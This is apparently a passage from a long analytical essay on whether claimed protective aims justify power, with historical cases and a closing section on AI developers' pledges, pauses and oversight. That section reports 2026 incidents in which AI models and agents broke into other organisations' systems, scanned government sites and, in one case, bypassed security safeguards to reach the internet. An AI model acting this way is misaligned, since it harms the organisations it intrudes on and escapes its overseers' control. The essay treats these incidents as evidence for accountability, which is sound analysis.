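If the finding holds outside the laboratory, it weakens one reason for suspecting that people with protective aims deceive themselves. It also gives outsiders a reason not to go easy on them, since people who expect leniency because of their good reputation have less reason to be careful.

However, all these studies of character measure selfishness or small lapses. Acton worried about people who kill for their religion, and Price about leaders who break rules for the sake of their group. A strong moral identity might stop an official from taking a bribe but make it easier for him to deceive the public for a good cause. To test this, an experiment would have to let people break a rule for somebody else's benefit.

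### What audits do to mayors

Brazil has provided some of the best evidence on scrutiny of real officials. In 2003 its federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. The lottery matters because auditors who choose their own targets usually go where they already suspect something.

In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the reports on 476 municipalities to compare first-term mayors, who could run again, with second-term mayors, who could not. First-term mayors misappropriated 27% less. The difference was larger where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption, so the hope of re-election seemed to matter most where other checks were weak.

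Both groups of mayors held the same office with the same powers, so the comparison is about accountability rather than power. It supports Butterfield's suggestion that rulers behave badly when nothing restrains them. One objection is that second-term mayors have had more time to learn how to steal or to be corrupted by power. Ferraz and Finan tried to account for such differences, partly by looking at towns where the previous election had been very close.

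Because the lottery picked some towns more than once, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Ferraz, Finan and Eric Avis, could compare towns that auditors had visited before with towns they were visiting for the first time. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. Using a model of how mayors weigh risks, the researchers attributed most of the reduction in corruption to the risk of consequences other than losing votes, such as prosecution.

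An 8% reduction is modest. If the audits in the earlier example of the treasurer and the minister prevented 8% of the expected loss instead of half, auditing the minister would save 800 on average, which is still more than the audit's cost of 500. But the loss an official could cause would have to exceed 625,000, rather than 100,000, for an audit to pay for itself. The Brazilian figure probably understates what audits can do, however, because it compares audited towns with towns that had never been audited but whose mayors knew the lottery might pick them next. It therefore excludes any effect of the risk of an audit.

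### When people resent being controlled

Scrutiny can also make people less willing to do their best. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one student, the "agent", 120 points. The agent could pass any number of them to another student, the "principal", who received twice that number. Before the agent decided, the principal could either set a minimum or leave the agent free to choose. A purely selfish agent would pass on nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so a selfish principal who expected this would always set one.

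| Minimum available | Average passed on when free | Average passed on when controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

On average, principals did better when they imposed no minimum. When they could impose a minimum of 10, those who left the agent free received 46 points and those who imposed it received 35. The low minimum reduced principals' returns the most because it signalled distrust without preventing much selfishness, much as Pettit feared about rules made for knaves. A minimum of 20 hardly reduced their returns.

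When the researchers set the minimum themselves, so that it didn't reflect the principal's opinion, agents gave no less. This suggests that people resent the distrust more than the rule. If so, an audit that any town can face by lottery, or that every minister must face by law, should cause less resentment than one ordered because someone doubts a particular person. When Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012, they also found harmful effects from control, but these were smaller and usually didn't make it counterproductive.

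Agents in the experiment could be more or less generous but couldn't steal, while the Brazilian auditors looked for missing money and broken rules and didn't measure how hard a mayor worked. A government could therefore find that audits reduce theft but also discourage officials from volunteering for difficult jobs.

### How people judge those who claim good motives

The evidence above is about how people under scrutiny behave, but the people scrutinizing them can also make mistakes. In *Tainted Altruism* (2014), George Newman and Daylian Cain asked people to judge a man who volunteered at the workplace of a woman he wanted to impress. Participants thought worse of him if the workplace was a homeless shelter than if it was a coffee shop, even though only the shelter work was charitable.

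Newman and Cain attributed this to what people compare him with. When a selfish motive leads someone to do good, observers imagine how much more he could have done with a purer one, but they don't make that comparison when someone is only selfish. Reminding people that a company with a charity campaign could have given nothing made them judge it less harshly. This gives some experimental support to the "Copenhagen" complaint about blaming whoever gets involved. Anyone who profits from a protective mission can expect harsher judgment than a rival who only wants the profit, and some of that extra harshness may be a mistake.

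A better reason to think badly of hypocrites is that their condemnation of others misleads people about their own conduct. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that when someone condemns a kind of wrongdoing, listeners infer that the person doesn't do it. Condemnation convinced them more than a direct statement of good behaviour did, so participants judged a hypocrite more harshly than someone who directly lied about behaving well.

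Participants did not think badly of people who condemned something but admitted doing it themselves. Admitting an unrelated fault didn't help. On this account, people object to the false signal that the condemner behaves better, not to the gap between someone's values and actions. A safety-motivated actor who warns about a danger and openly says "we are adding to it" avoids that objection. The admission makes the actor more honest but does not reduce the danger.

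### From students and mayors to presidents

Students in these experiments had power for a few hours at most, over small sums and strangers, and usually knew that nobody would identify or punish them. Presidents hold power for years and have much more to gain from it, and they are surrounded by people who want something from them and watched by journalists. Bendahan and colleagues list some of these limits themselves, including that their leaders ran no risk of being caught.

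Holding an office may also affect people differently from feeling powerful. Wei and Jiao's *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (2025) pooled 261 results from 154 papers and found that a powerful position makes people feel powerful, which makes them bolder and less restrained, but also directly makes them more restrained. The feeling predicted behaviour better than the position did. Experiments in which people only remember having power produce the feeling without the duties or visibility of an office, so their results may exaggerate how recklessly office-holders behave.

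The mayors are closer to presidents, since they held real offices and handled public money. Second-term American presidents and Brazilian mayors can't run again. But mayors have courts and a national government above them. If audits deter mayors mainly through the threat of legal action, exposure alone may do less to deter a former president who can't be prosecuted for official acts. Chief executives don't face voters, though a board can dismiss them. The Brazilian results also come from public accounts, where auditors know how much money should be there. It is much harder to audit a judgment about whether a war or a new technology is too dangerous.

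The evidence is far from supporting a strong presumption of guilt, as a rough calculation shows. In the pandemic study, supervisors were 0.19 standard deviations above other workers in rule-breaking. Suppose people's tendency to do serious wrong follows a bell curve, and 1% of ordinary people have a strong enough tendency to do it. If powerful people have the same spread but an average 0.19 standard deviations higher, the share among them would be 1.6%. Given the unexplained payment in the earlier example, which was ten times more likely if someone was guilty, the chance of guilt would be about 14% for the powerful person and 9% for the ordinary one.

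For the powerful to start from the 5% rate used in that example, their average would have to be almost 0.7 standard deviations higher, more than three times the difference Kim and Guinote found. The gap could be wider for presidents and chief executives than for supervisors. Kim and Guinote cite a study of the British civil service in which managers were more dominant than the general public, and dominance rose with seniority.

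## What followed when governments and weapons scientists claimed protective aims

The Brazilian mayors handled ordinary public money and did not have to claim to be saving lives. Governments make that claim whenever they declare a state of emergency. About nine in ten national constitutions provide for one, usually by temporarily giving the executive more power and citizens fewer rights. If Locke was right that rulers need such power to act quickly, countries that give their leaders more of it should lose fewer people in disasters.

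### Emergency powers and deaths in disasters

In *Emergencies*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested this on up to 1,511 yearly records from 122 countries that had natural disasters between 1990 and 2011. They chose natural disasters because governments can't start an earthquake as an excuse to take power. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how easily the government can declare an emergency, and separately on how much power it gains by doing so. The second score averages three things: the power to dissolve parliament, to suspend rights, and to seize property and censor the media.

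They also allowed for other influences on the death toll, including how many people the disaster affected, the country's population and income, its type of government and the previous year's deaths. Even so, more people died where the constitution gave the government more power. Their main estimate implies about 31% more deaths for each of the three powers that a constitution grants in full (plausible range 8% to 59%). The power to suspend rights had the clearest link with deaths. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference overall.

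Bjørnskov and Voigt think many governments use disasters as pretexts. Censorship, for example, may help a government stay in power without helping anyone find survivors. They found that after larger disasters, governments with more emergency powers increased regulation and spending by more than other governments did. They suggest this may get in the way of private relief.

The pattern was the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, which counts against this explanation, because powers that a government never invoked can't easily have caused deaths. Some governments may have acted as if there were an emergency without declaring one. But constitutions that let leaders suspend rights may also be more common in countries that are badly run in ways the controls don't capture, such as lax enforcement of building codes. Bjørnskov and Voigt checked whether disaster-prone countries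 write more permissive constitutions and found no sign that they do, but that doesn't rule out a link between permissive constitutions and bad government.

Their evidence on human rights is weaker. They conclude that governments with more emergency powers violated rights more in serious disasters, but none of the relevant estimates for their two human rights indices is statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that there is no sign the extra powers saved lives. Voigt still sees a case for emergency clauses, because governments without them tend to pass ordinary laws that become permanent.

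### The pandemic

Covid-19 gave almost every government the same reason to claim more power at the same time. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022) counted as many as 93 states of emergency in March 2020 and an average of 51 in later waves. That drop may overstate how much power governments gave back. *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that many governments used executive decrees as a substitute for states of emergency, and concluded that many had used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media.

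Some governments broke their own emergency rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classed 115 of 853 declarations (13%) as unlawful and found that autocracies were more likely to break the rules. During the pandemic, however, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, as Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) report in *Covid and the Constitution*. They also found that both a better rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk.

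The earlier study also found more unlawful declarations where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. The requirement itself may not have done harm, since declaring an emergency without that vote is unlawful only where the vote is required. Counts of unlawful emergencies therefore partly measure how strict the law was. However, this can't explain why permissive provisions also raised the risk during the pandemic.

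Hungary and Poland show how hard it is to tell whether an emergency caused the democratic decline that followed it. CIDOB (2025) cites a 2021 Freedom House report that found Europe's greatest declines in democratic quality there, but the ruling parties in both countries had been attacking the courts for years before COVID-19. *The Consequences of COVID-19 Emergency Risk Mismanagement*, a study of Slovakia, found that formal legal limits achieve little unless officials are committed to them.

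### The internment of Japanese Americans

In February 1942, about ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt let military commanders exclude anyone they chose from areas they considered at risk of spying and sabotage. General John DeWitt, who commanded the western states, used this power to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. The government confined more than 100,000 people, most of them American citizens, in camps. Marc Iyeki quotes DeWitt's recommendation for the removal, which called the Japanese "an enemy race" whose "racial strains are undiluted" even in those born in the United States.

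Two citizens who disobeyed took their cases to the Supreme Court. Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, broke a curfew and refused to report for removal, and Fred Korematsu stayed in a part of California he was required to leave. Neither man's loyalty was in doubt. According to Schroeder (1987), the government argued in *Hirabayashi v. US* that an unknown number of Japanese Americans were disloyal and that there was no time to identify them. In 1943 the Court unanimously upheld Hirabayashi's conviction because it could not reject the military's judgment as unfounded. In 1944 it upheld Korematsu's conviction, six to three, on the same reasoning.

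The government had evidence against much of this argument. Neal Katyal, acting Solicitor General in 2011, acknowledged in *Confession of Error* that his wartime predecessor knew of a naval intelligence report that undermined it. The report found that only a small percentage of Japanese Americans posed a potential threat, and that the most dangerous were already known or in custody. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had also discredited claims that Japanese Americans were sending radio signals to enemy submarines.

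Government lawyers argued over whether to tell the Court about evidence against DeWitt's account of the radio signals. In *Court Reverses Korematsu Conviction*, Judge Marilyn Patel (1984) traced three versions of a footnote in the government's brief. The first warned that his account conflicted with "information in the possession of the Department of Justice". The second said only that it conflicted with the department's "views", and the final version left out the conflict. Edward Ennis, a department lawyer, had urged his superiors to correct what he called "lies".

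The War Department hid DeWitt's original report even from the Justice Department. DeWitt thought it was impossible to separate loyal from disloyal Japanese Americans however long anyone took, so the report had not relied on a shortage of time. War Department officials suggested about 55 changes, had him add that "time was of the essence", and tried to destroy every copy of the original. The researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found the one surviving copy in 1982. Patel vacated Korematsu's conviction in 1984, and an appeals court ruled in 1987 that both of Hirabayashi's convictions should also be vacated.

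The Supreme Court was an outside judge with the power to free both men, but it didn't have the records. It gave what a later court called "special credence" to the Solicitor General's word, much as judges now presume that officials have acted properly. If it had asked the FCC about the radio signals, it could have learned that the FCC had told DeWitt in detail there was no illegal transmission. Wartime secrecy didn't prevent such an inquiry, because the justices could have read the reply in private.

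The justices who upheld the exclusion order could have doubted, without seeing secret papers, the army's claim that it had no time to examine people individually. Justice Frank Murphy pointed out in his dissent that the army had waited months after Pearl Harbor to issue its first exclusion order, and that British tribunals had examined about 74,000 Germans and Austrians individually in six months. Britain later interned thousands of them anyway, when it feared invasion in 1940. DeWitt's original report would have been harder to find, because a judge would have had to question him under oath or order the army to keep its drafts.

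Patel thought it was impossible to say whether better evidence would have changed the result, while the 1987 court thought the Supreme Court would probably have ruled differently. On the day it ruled against Korematsu, the Supreme Court also held that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal. The army had just announced that it would end the mass exclusion. By then, many people had spent more than two years in camps.

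### A bomb to deter Hitler

Joseph Rotblat's motives are much less open to doubt than DeWitt's, so the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a better test of sincere protective aims. Rotblat was a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he explained that he had worked on the bomb because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. He didn't want the Allies to use theirs, even against Germany.

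Rotblat joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944 and soon doubted that he should be there. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. That March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late in the year Rotblat learned that Germany had long since given up on building a bomb, and he left before Christmas. Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* dates the German decision to as early as 1942.

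The race to build an atomic bomb was one-sided for more than two years. The scientists had reason to fear a German bomb, since German chemists had discovered fission and the Allies knew little about their progress. But when Allied investigators learned in late 1944 how little Germany had achieved, nobody had to justify the project again, and it continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

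Rotblat described several reasons why his colleagues stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off worrying about its future use until peace came. Some agreed with him but feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He thought most scientists weren't troubled and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

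Some of the bomb's scientists also had a protective reason for their work. The physicist Robert Wilson organised a meeting at Los Alamos about the bomb's consequences. He later recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded those present that the world had to know about the weapon before it designed the United Nations. Oppenheimer argued that if the bomb stayed secret, the next war might begin with it. This was a serious argument for revealing the bomb, but a demonstration might have done that without destroying a city. A group of project scientists in Chicago proposed one in June 1945.

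The hope of saving lives by ending the war with Japan quickly was serious too, and historians still dispute whether Japan would have surrendered soon without the bombs. But this argument differed from the one that had brought Rotblat into the Manhattan Project, which was that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler. Ending the war quickly meant using the bomb, or at least threatening to, against a country that had none. The two bombs killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945.

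Richard Feynman, another physicist at Los Alamos, joined because of the German threat and later blamed himself for not reconsidering when Germany lost. He wasn't deceiving anybody. He had thought carefully about his reason for starting, but then became absorbed in difficult work with people he liked, and it didn't occur to him to ask whether he should continue. A written commitment to review the project if the threat ended would have prompted him to ask, though he might still have stayed.

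Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to question the Manhattan Project. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, asked about one of the project's huge factories. The Secretary of War asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) recounts that security officers compiled a dossier accusing Rotblat of spying, and that he was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His departure had no visible effect on the project. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that a race would slow only slightly if the worried people left, but one man's unexplained departure is a poor test of what would happen if a large group resigned publicly.

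### New Zealand gives its powers back

New Zealand declared a state of national emergency on 25 March 2020, when it had about 200 known Covid cases. By law, it expired after seven days unless extended. The government extended it six times and let it end on 13 May, after the lockdown had almost eliminated the virus. Fewer New Zealanders died that year than in a normal year.

Parliament wasn't sitting as usual, so it set up a committee to question ministers and officials. The leader of the opposition chaired it, opposition members had a majority, and the public could watch online. Andrew Borrowdale, a lawyer, challenged the lockdown in court. In August 2020 the High Court ruled that the stay-at-home orders had been unlawful for the first nine days, though it considered them necessary and proportionate. By then Parliament had passed a new law for pandemic restrictions, which would lapse unless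 members voted to renew it every 90 days.

Some restrictions continued after the emergency ended. In 2022 the High Court found that the system for rationing places in border quarantine had infringed some citizens' right to come home. The government dropped the last compulsory rules in August 2023. Even in this favourable case, the government took more than three years to give back all the power, and it lost twice in court during that time.

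### Which conditions made a difference

The three cases compare as follows on three of the conditions proposed for a safety exception.

| | Time limit | Outside judge | Openness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internment | None | The Supreme Court, which deferred to the army | Officials withheld contrary evidence |
| Manhattan Project | None | None with real access | Secret from the public and most of Congress |
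| New Zealand | Seven days, renewable | The High Court, which ruled against the government | Public hearings led by the opposition |

Time limits and openness separate New Zealand from the other two. The internment cases also had an outside judge, but New Zealand's judges were willing to rule against the government during a crisis, even over a policy they thought was justified. Openness may matter partly because it makes such judges useful. Even a completely independent court can approve a false story if it sees only the evidence officials choose to show it.

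The time limits probably did less than they appear to in the table, because a government can keep renewing a seven-day emergency. New Zealand's leaders also had little reason to hold on to their powers once the virus had almost gone, and they faced an election that year. Their country wasn't at war, and everybody could see the danger for themselves. Any of these differences might explain the better outcome.

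Three cases are also very weak evidence. Suppose these conditions had no effect, and a coin toss decided whether each was present in each case. There would still be a 33% chance of at least one being present in the good case and absent from both bad ones. Such a pattern is even easier to find when people choose cases whose outcomes they already know, as happened here.

A better test would start with a complete list of emergencies and record the limits on each one before looking at what happened. The 853 declarations that Bjørnskov and colleagues collected would be a good starting point. Their study examined whether governments obeyed their constitutions, so someone would still have to find out which governments used their powers for the stated purpose and how long they took to give them up.

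## What AI developers have promised and done

New Zealand's ministers got their emergency powers from a law, and a court and an opposition-led committee could hold them to it. AI developers have mostly set their own limits and judged for themselves whether they kept to them. The largest companies all say they want to build AI safely, so outsiders can at least compare their promises with their actions.

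Comparing AI developers by the promises they have kept and the failures they have reported can be misleading. A company can keep every promise because it promised very little, and a company that looks hard for its own failures will have more to report.

### Promises a company can rewrite

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose stated aim was to make AI benefit all of humanity. It later created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. OpenAI said it needed the new structure to raise the enormous sums that advanced AI costs.

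Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued it, claiming it had abandoned its original purpose. OpenAI answered that he was trying to slow down a competitor. That may well be true, but his complaint could still be sound, and few other people were in a position to bring one. OpenAI is registered in Delaware, where only fairly large shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. The public can't, although state officials who oversee charities have some power over OpenAI's nonprofit.

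Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. The trust is meant to keep investors from overriding the company's mission. Its power in a serious conflict depends on details such as whether those directors could dismiss the chief executive.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place before it builds more capable models. Earlier versions contained its best-known promise, to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It justified the change with the same "better us than others" argument that it gives for building frontier models.

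Even if that argument is sound, a promise to pause is easy for a company to keep when it is far ahead. The promise matters most when rivals are close, and Anthropic removed it for that case. A promise doesn't bind a company that can withdraw it once it becomes hard to keep, because nobody outside can enforce it.

Three months before the revision, Mikhail Samin, the critic whom Ngo answered on LessWrong, had argued that Anthropic was untrustworthy. His main example was a promise, which Anthropic may never have made, not to release models more capable than the best ones already available. Two early investors, and a writer who had discussed the policy with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2022, came away believing that the company would hold back in this way. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. Some employees later said that holding back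 had been a rough strategy at the time and never a commitment.

Samin made other charges too. In 2023 Anthropic had written that it should act as though making AI safe might turn out to be extremely hard, until it had enough evidence to the contrary. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that the company would be unable to control the technology. Samin accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety laws in California and New York, and of making some departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, a practice he said it ended only after OpenAI was criticised for doing the same. He also doubted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because its powers might depend on an unpublished agreement with investors.

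Ngo thought "untrustworthy" was too vague to test unless Samin said whether he was comparing Anthropic with other AI companies, companies in general or some other standard. He also pointed out that leaders sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, which is a fair reply to several of the charges. Amodei, for example, could have become more optimistic between 2023 and 2025 because he had seen two more years of research. But someone who changes their mind about a promise can say so, and part of Samin's complaint was that Anthropic hadn't.

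Another participant had earlier listed possible explanations for what the investors believed. They might have read too much into a casual remark, or Amodei might have expressed himself badly, changed his mind, chosen vague words on purpose, lied or been confused himself. The participant argued that people don't need to know which it was, because every explanation except the first is a reason to put less weight on the next reassurance. Arguments about Anthropic often confuse how far to rely on Amodei's word with how much he is to blame, which depends much more heavily on the explanation.

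Anthropic made more promises than its competitors, in more detail, and its critics have spent more time reading them, so none of this shows that it has kept fewer. Samin's evidence shows that an investor's impression from a private conversation is unreliable. A company can still change a written promise, but writing it down helps outsiders notice the change, as they did in February 2026.

### When outsiders learned about the break-ins

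In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI systems had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Most of these incidents happened while the companies were testing how well the models could hack. The table combines the timeline of announcements in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* with the dates OpenAI and Anthropic gave for the events. A dash means KTVU's timeline has no date.

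| Break-in | When it happened | When the company knew | When the company published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | During a review of 141,000 test runs | 30 July |
| Meta model at one company | — | — | 5 August |
| Google model at three companies | May | — | 18 September |

OpenAI seems to have published fastest, about ten days after the attack began and a day after it traced the attack to its own agents. But it had less opportunity to stay silent than the others, because Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July.

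Anthropic disclosed its incidents between three and four months after the earliest one, and Google between three and a half and four and a half months after. The delays were similar, but the companies published for different reasons. Anthropic announced its break-ins after its own staff had searched its records. Its announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, when every developer had a reason to look. Google disclosed its incidents after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

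The missing dates matter most for judging the companies' honesty. Google may have found out in September, which would mean it had poor monitoring but told the public quickly, or in May, which would mean it kept quiet for months. The gap between the event and the announcement is the same either way. A law or agreement requiring companies to publish the date they first suspected a break-in would let outsiders tell slow detection from slow disclosure.

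Anthropic and Meta blamed tests that had been set up wrongly. Irregular, an outside security firm, ran Meta's test, and the mistake gave the model access to the internet. Google said its model broke in during a test of its hacking ability. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an unprecedented cyber incident. A faulty test partly excuses a company, since the company didn't intend to attack anybody. That excuse is weaker after the first incident, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

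Ranking the companies by how many break-ins they reported would be a mistake, because the count depends partly on how many runs each company reviewed. Suppose each of Anthropic's first three reported break-ins came from a single run, a rate of one per 47,000 runs. Another company whose models were just as dangerous, but which reviewed only a tenth as many runs, would have about a 74% chance of finding none and could then truthfully announce that it knew of no incidents. Any penalty based on reported break-ins would therefore need to come with a duty to look for them.

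More reports about OpenAI came out in late September. The company disclosed that its agents had obtained some data from American government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) described an allegation that the company's agents had repeatedly scanned a United Nations site over three months. KTVU's timeline also includes an attempt to break into a Canadian government website. Transluce, an AI evaluation group, thought the attempt resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute it to them.

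The Canadian case shows the limits of what outsiders can find out. A victim can often see that somebody has entered its systems or tried to, but may need the developer's logs to work out whose agents they were.

OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on their last visit. OpenAI then removed confidential information from their report and commented on it, and they changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

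METR and Redwood stood by their findings, praised the access they finally got, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed from the report. They also admitted that a worry had influenced what they included: if they were too hard on OpenAI, other developers might not let investigators in after a serious incident. Evaluators who depend on invitations will always have this worry, however honest they are. Readers therefore have reason to think that the truth may be somewhat worse than the report describes, but they can't tell how much worse.

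Employees can know about a danger long before the public does. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian report, cites five people familiar with the matter who said that staff had raised concerns about weak internal security with OpenAI's executives and board. The staff thought too many employees could read technical documents unrelated to their work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access, and that the shared code didn't contain the numerical parameters that make its models work. Both accounts could be accurate. The public learned of the warnings only because people disclosed them without permission.

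### Pauses, and what they cost

The companies have also held themselves back in ways that probably cost them money. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. At the end of that month it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to KTVU, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour.

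Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay, moving the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive repeated that stopping AI development would be neither possible nor desirable, but said that companies now had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that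 the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the delay. OpenAI's September delay, by contrast, followed a specific failure. Anthropic's delay also went beyond what its February policy required, since rivals were close behind and the pledge to pause was no longer in force. The policy would have been a poor guide to what the company did nine months later.

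Both companies also moved staff. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic says it reassigned more than 100 people from teams that make models more capable to work on safety and security, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. An unnamed source cited by Mediafax said that in August OpenAI had moved about a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems to security work.

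The most detailed sceptical account is a blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. It asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened. No outsider saw the original date, and no outsider will see when training starts. Anthropic will also decide for itself when its safety work is good enough to continue.

The author still thinks the delay is probably real, because Anthropic first mentioned it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors. This is better evidence than the essay, since a company can be sued for false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic therefore described the delay to investors as a risk a month before it described it to everyone else as a safety measure. The two descriptions are compatible, because a delay can improve safety and also lose the company money.

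It is unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. The company had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so its customers noticed little. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that same day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

An announcement that nobody can check, and that may help the share price, is weak evidence about a company's motives. Suppose 60% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones would make it. Someone who thought a company had a 50% chance of being sincere should raise that to 60% after the announcement. In the earlier example, a company's agreement to let a regulator block its products raised the same chance to 89%.

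Holding back a finished product is easier to verify than delaying training, because anyone can see that the product isn't on sale. This makes OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra better evidence of restraint than a training delay would be. But outsiders can't tell whether a company shelved a model because it was dangerous or because it didn't work well. Zvi's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI had released a later version, Astra 6.2, by late November. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in the meantime, which is the purpose of a pause, or it may have lowered its standards. Only people who had seen the test results for both models could tell which.

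Amodei has claimed a far larger sacrifice than six weeks of training. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. But he is comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and Anthropic is the main source for both.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first step towards stopping AI systems from building their own successors without human guidance. Tech Trenches objects that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic will decide what qualifies. The boundary is hard to draw even in good faith, because a method for finding a model's mistakes can also be used to make the model better.

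The law Amodei wants would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the limit Anthropic has accepted alone. A cynic could say that he wants credit for a limit he doesn't expect to face. His request also makes sense if he is sincere, because a company that waits falls behind only if its rivals don't wait too. The February revision followed the same logic. Both suggest that Anthropic will restrain itself when the sacrifice is small or shared, but neither is much evidence of what it would do if it had to make a large sacrifice alone.

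### Who can check

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei described AI companies as a tier of risk because they control the data centres and the most capable models, and are in daily contact with a huge number of people. He was accepting that his own company should be examined more closely, as Acton thought popes should be. This protected him from the charge of hypocrisy, but it didn't give anyone else the means to examine Anthropic.

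The four companies compare as follows. All of them also publish safety policies, which they can rewrite.

| | Stated aim | Binding commitment | What happened | Who could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | AI that benefits all of humanity | Purpose as a public benefit corporation | Break-in at Hugging Face, training delayed, GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Hugging Face, then METR and Redwood by invitation |
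| Anthropic | A safe transition to powerful AI | Purpose as a public benefit corporation | Break-ins at several organisations, pause pledge dropped, training delayed | METR by invitation |
| Google | AI developed boldly and responsibly | None beyond general law | Break-ins at three companies | Journalists |
| Meta | Superintelligence for everyone | None beyond general law | Break-in at one company, Muse delayed | Irregular, which ran the test |

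All four companies had break-ins, whatever their aims. Their aims matched their later restraint slightly more closely, as Anthropic, whose public identity depends most on safety, was the first to commit to outside evaluators. But four companies are too few to separate the effect of aims from the effects of size, recent incidents and plans to sell shares.

Amodei made that commitment in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that every frontier company have outside evaluators working among its staff, with roughly the access that employees have. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors work for the government, whereas the AI companies would choose their own evaluators.

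Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar pledge within days. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators.

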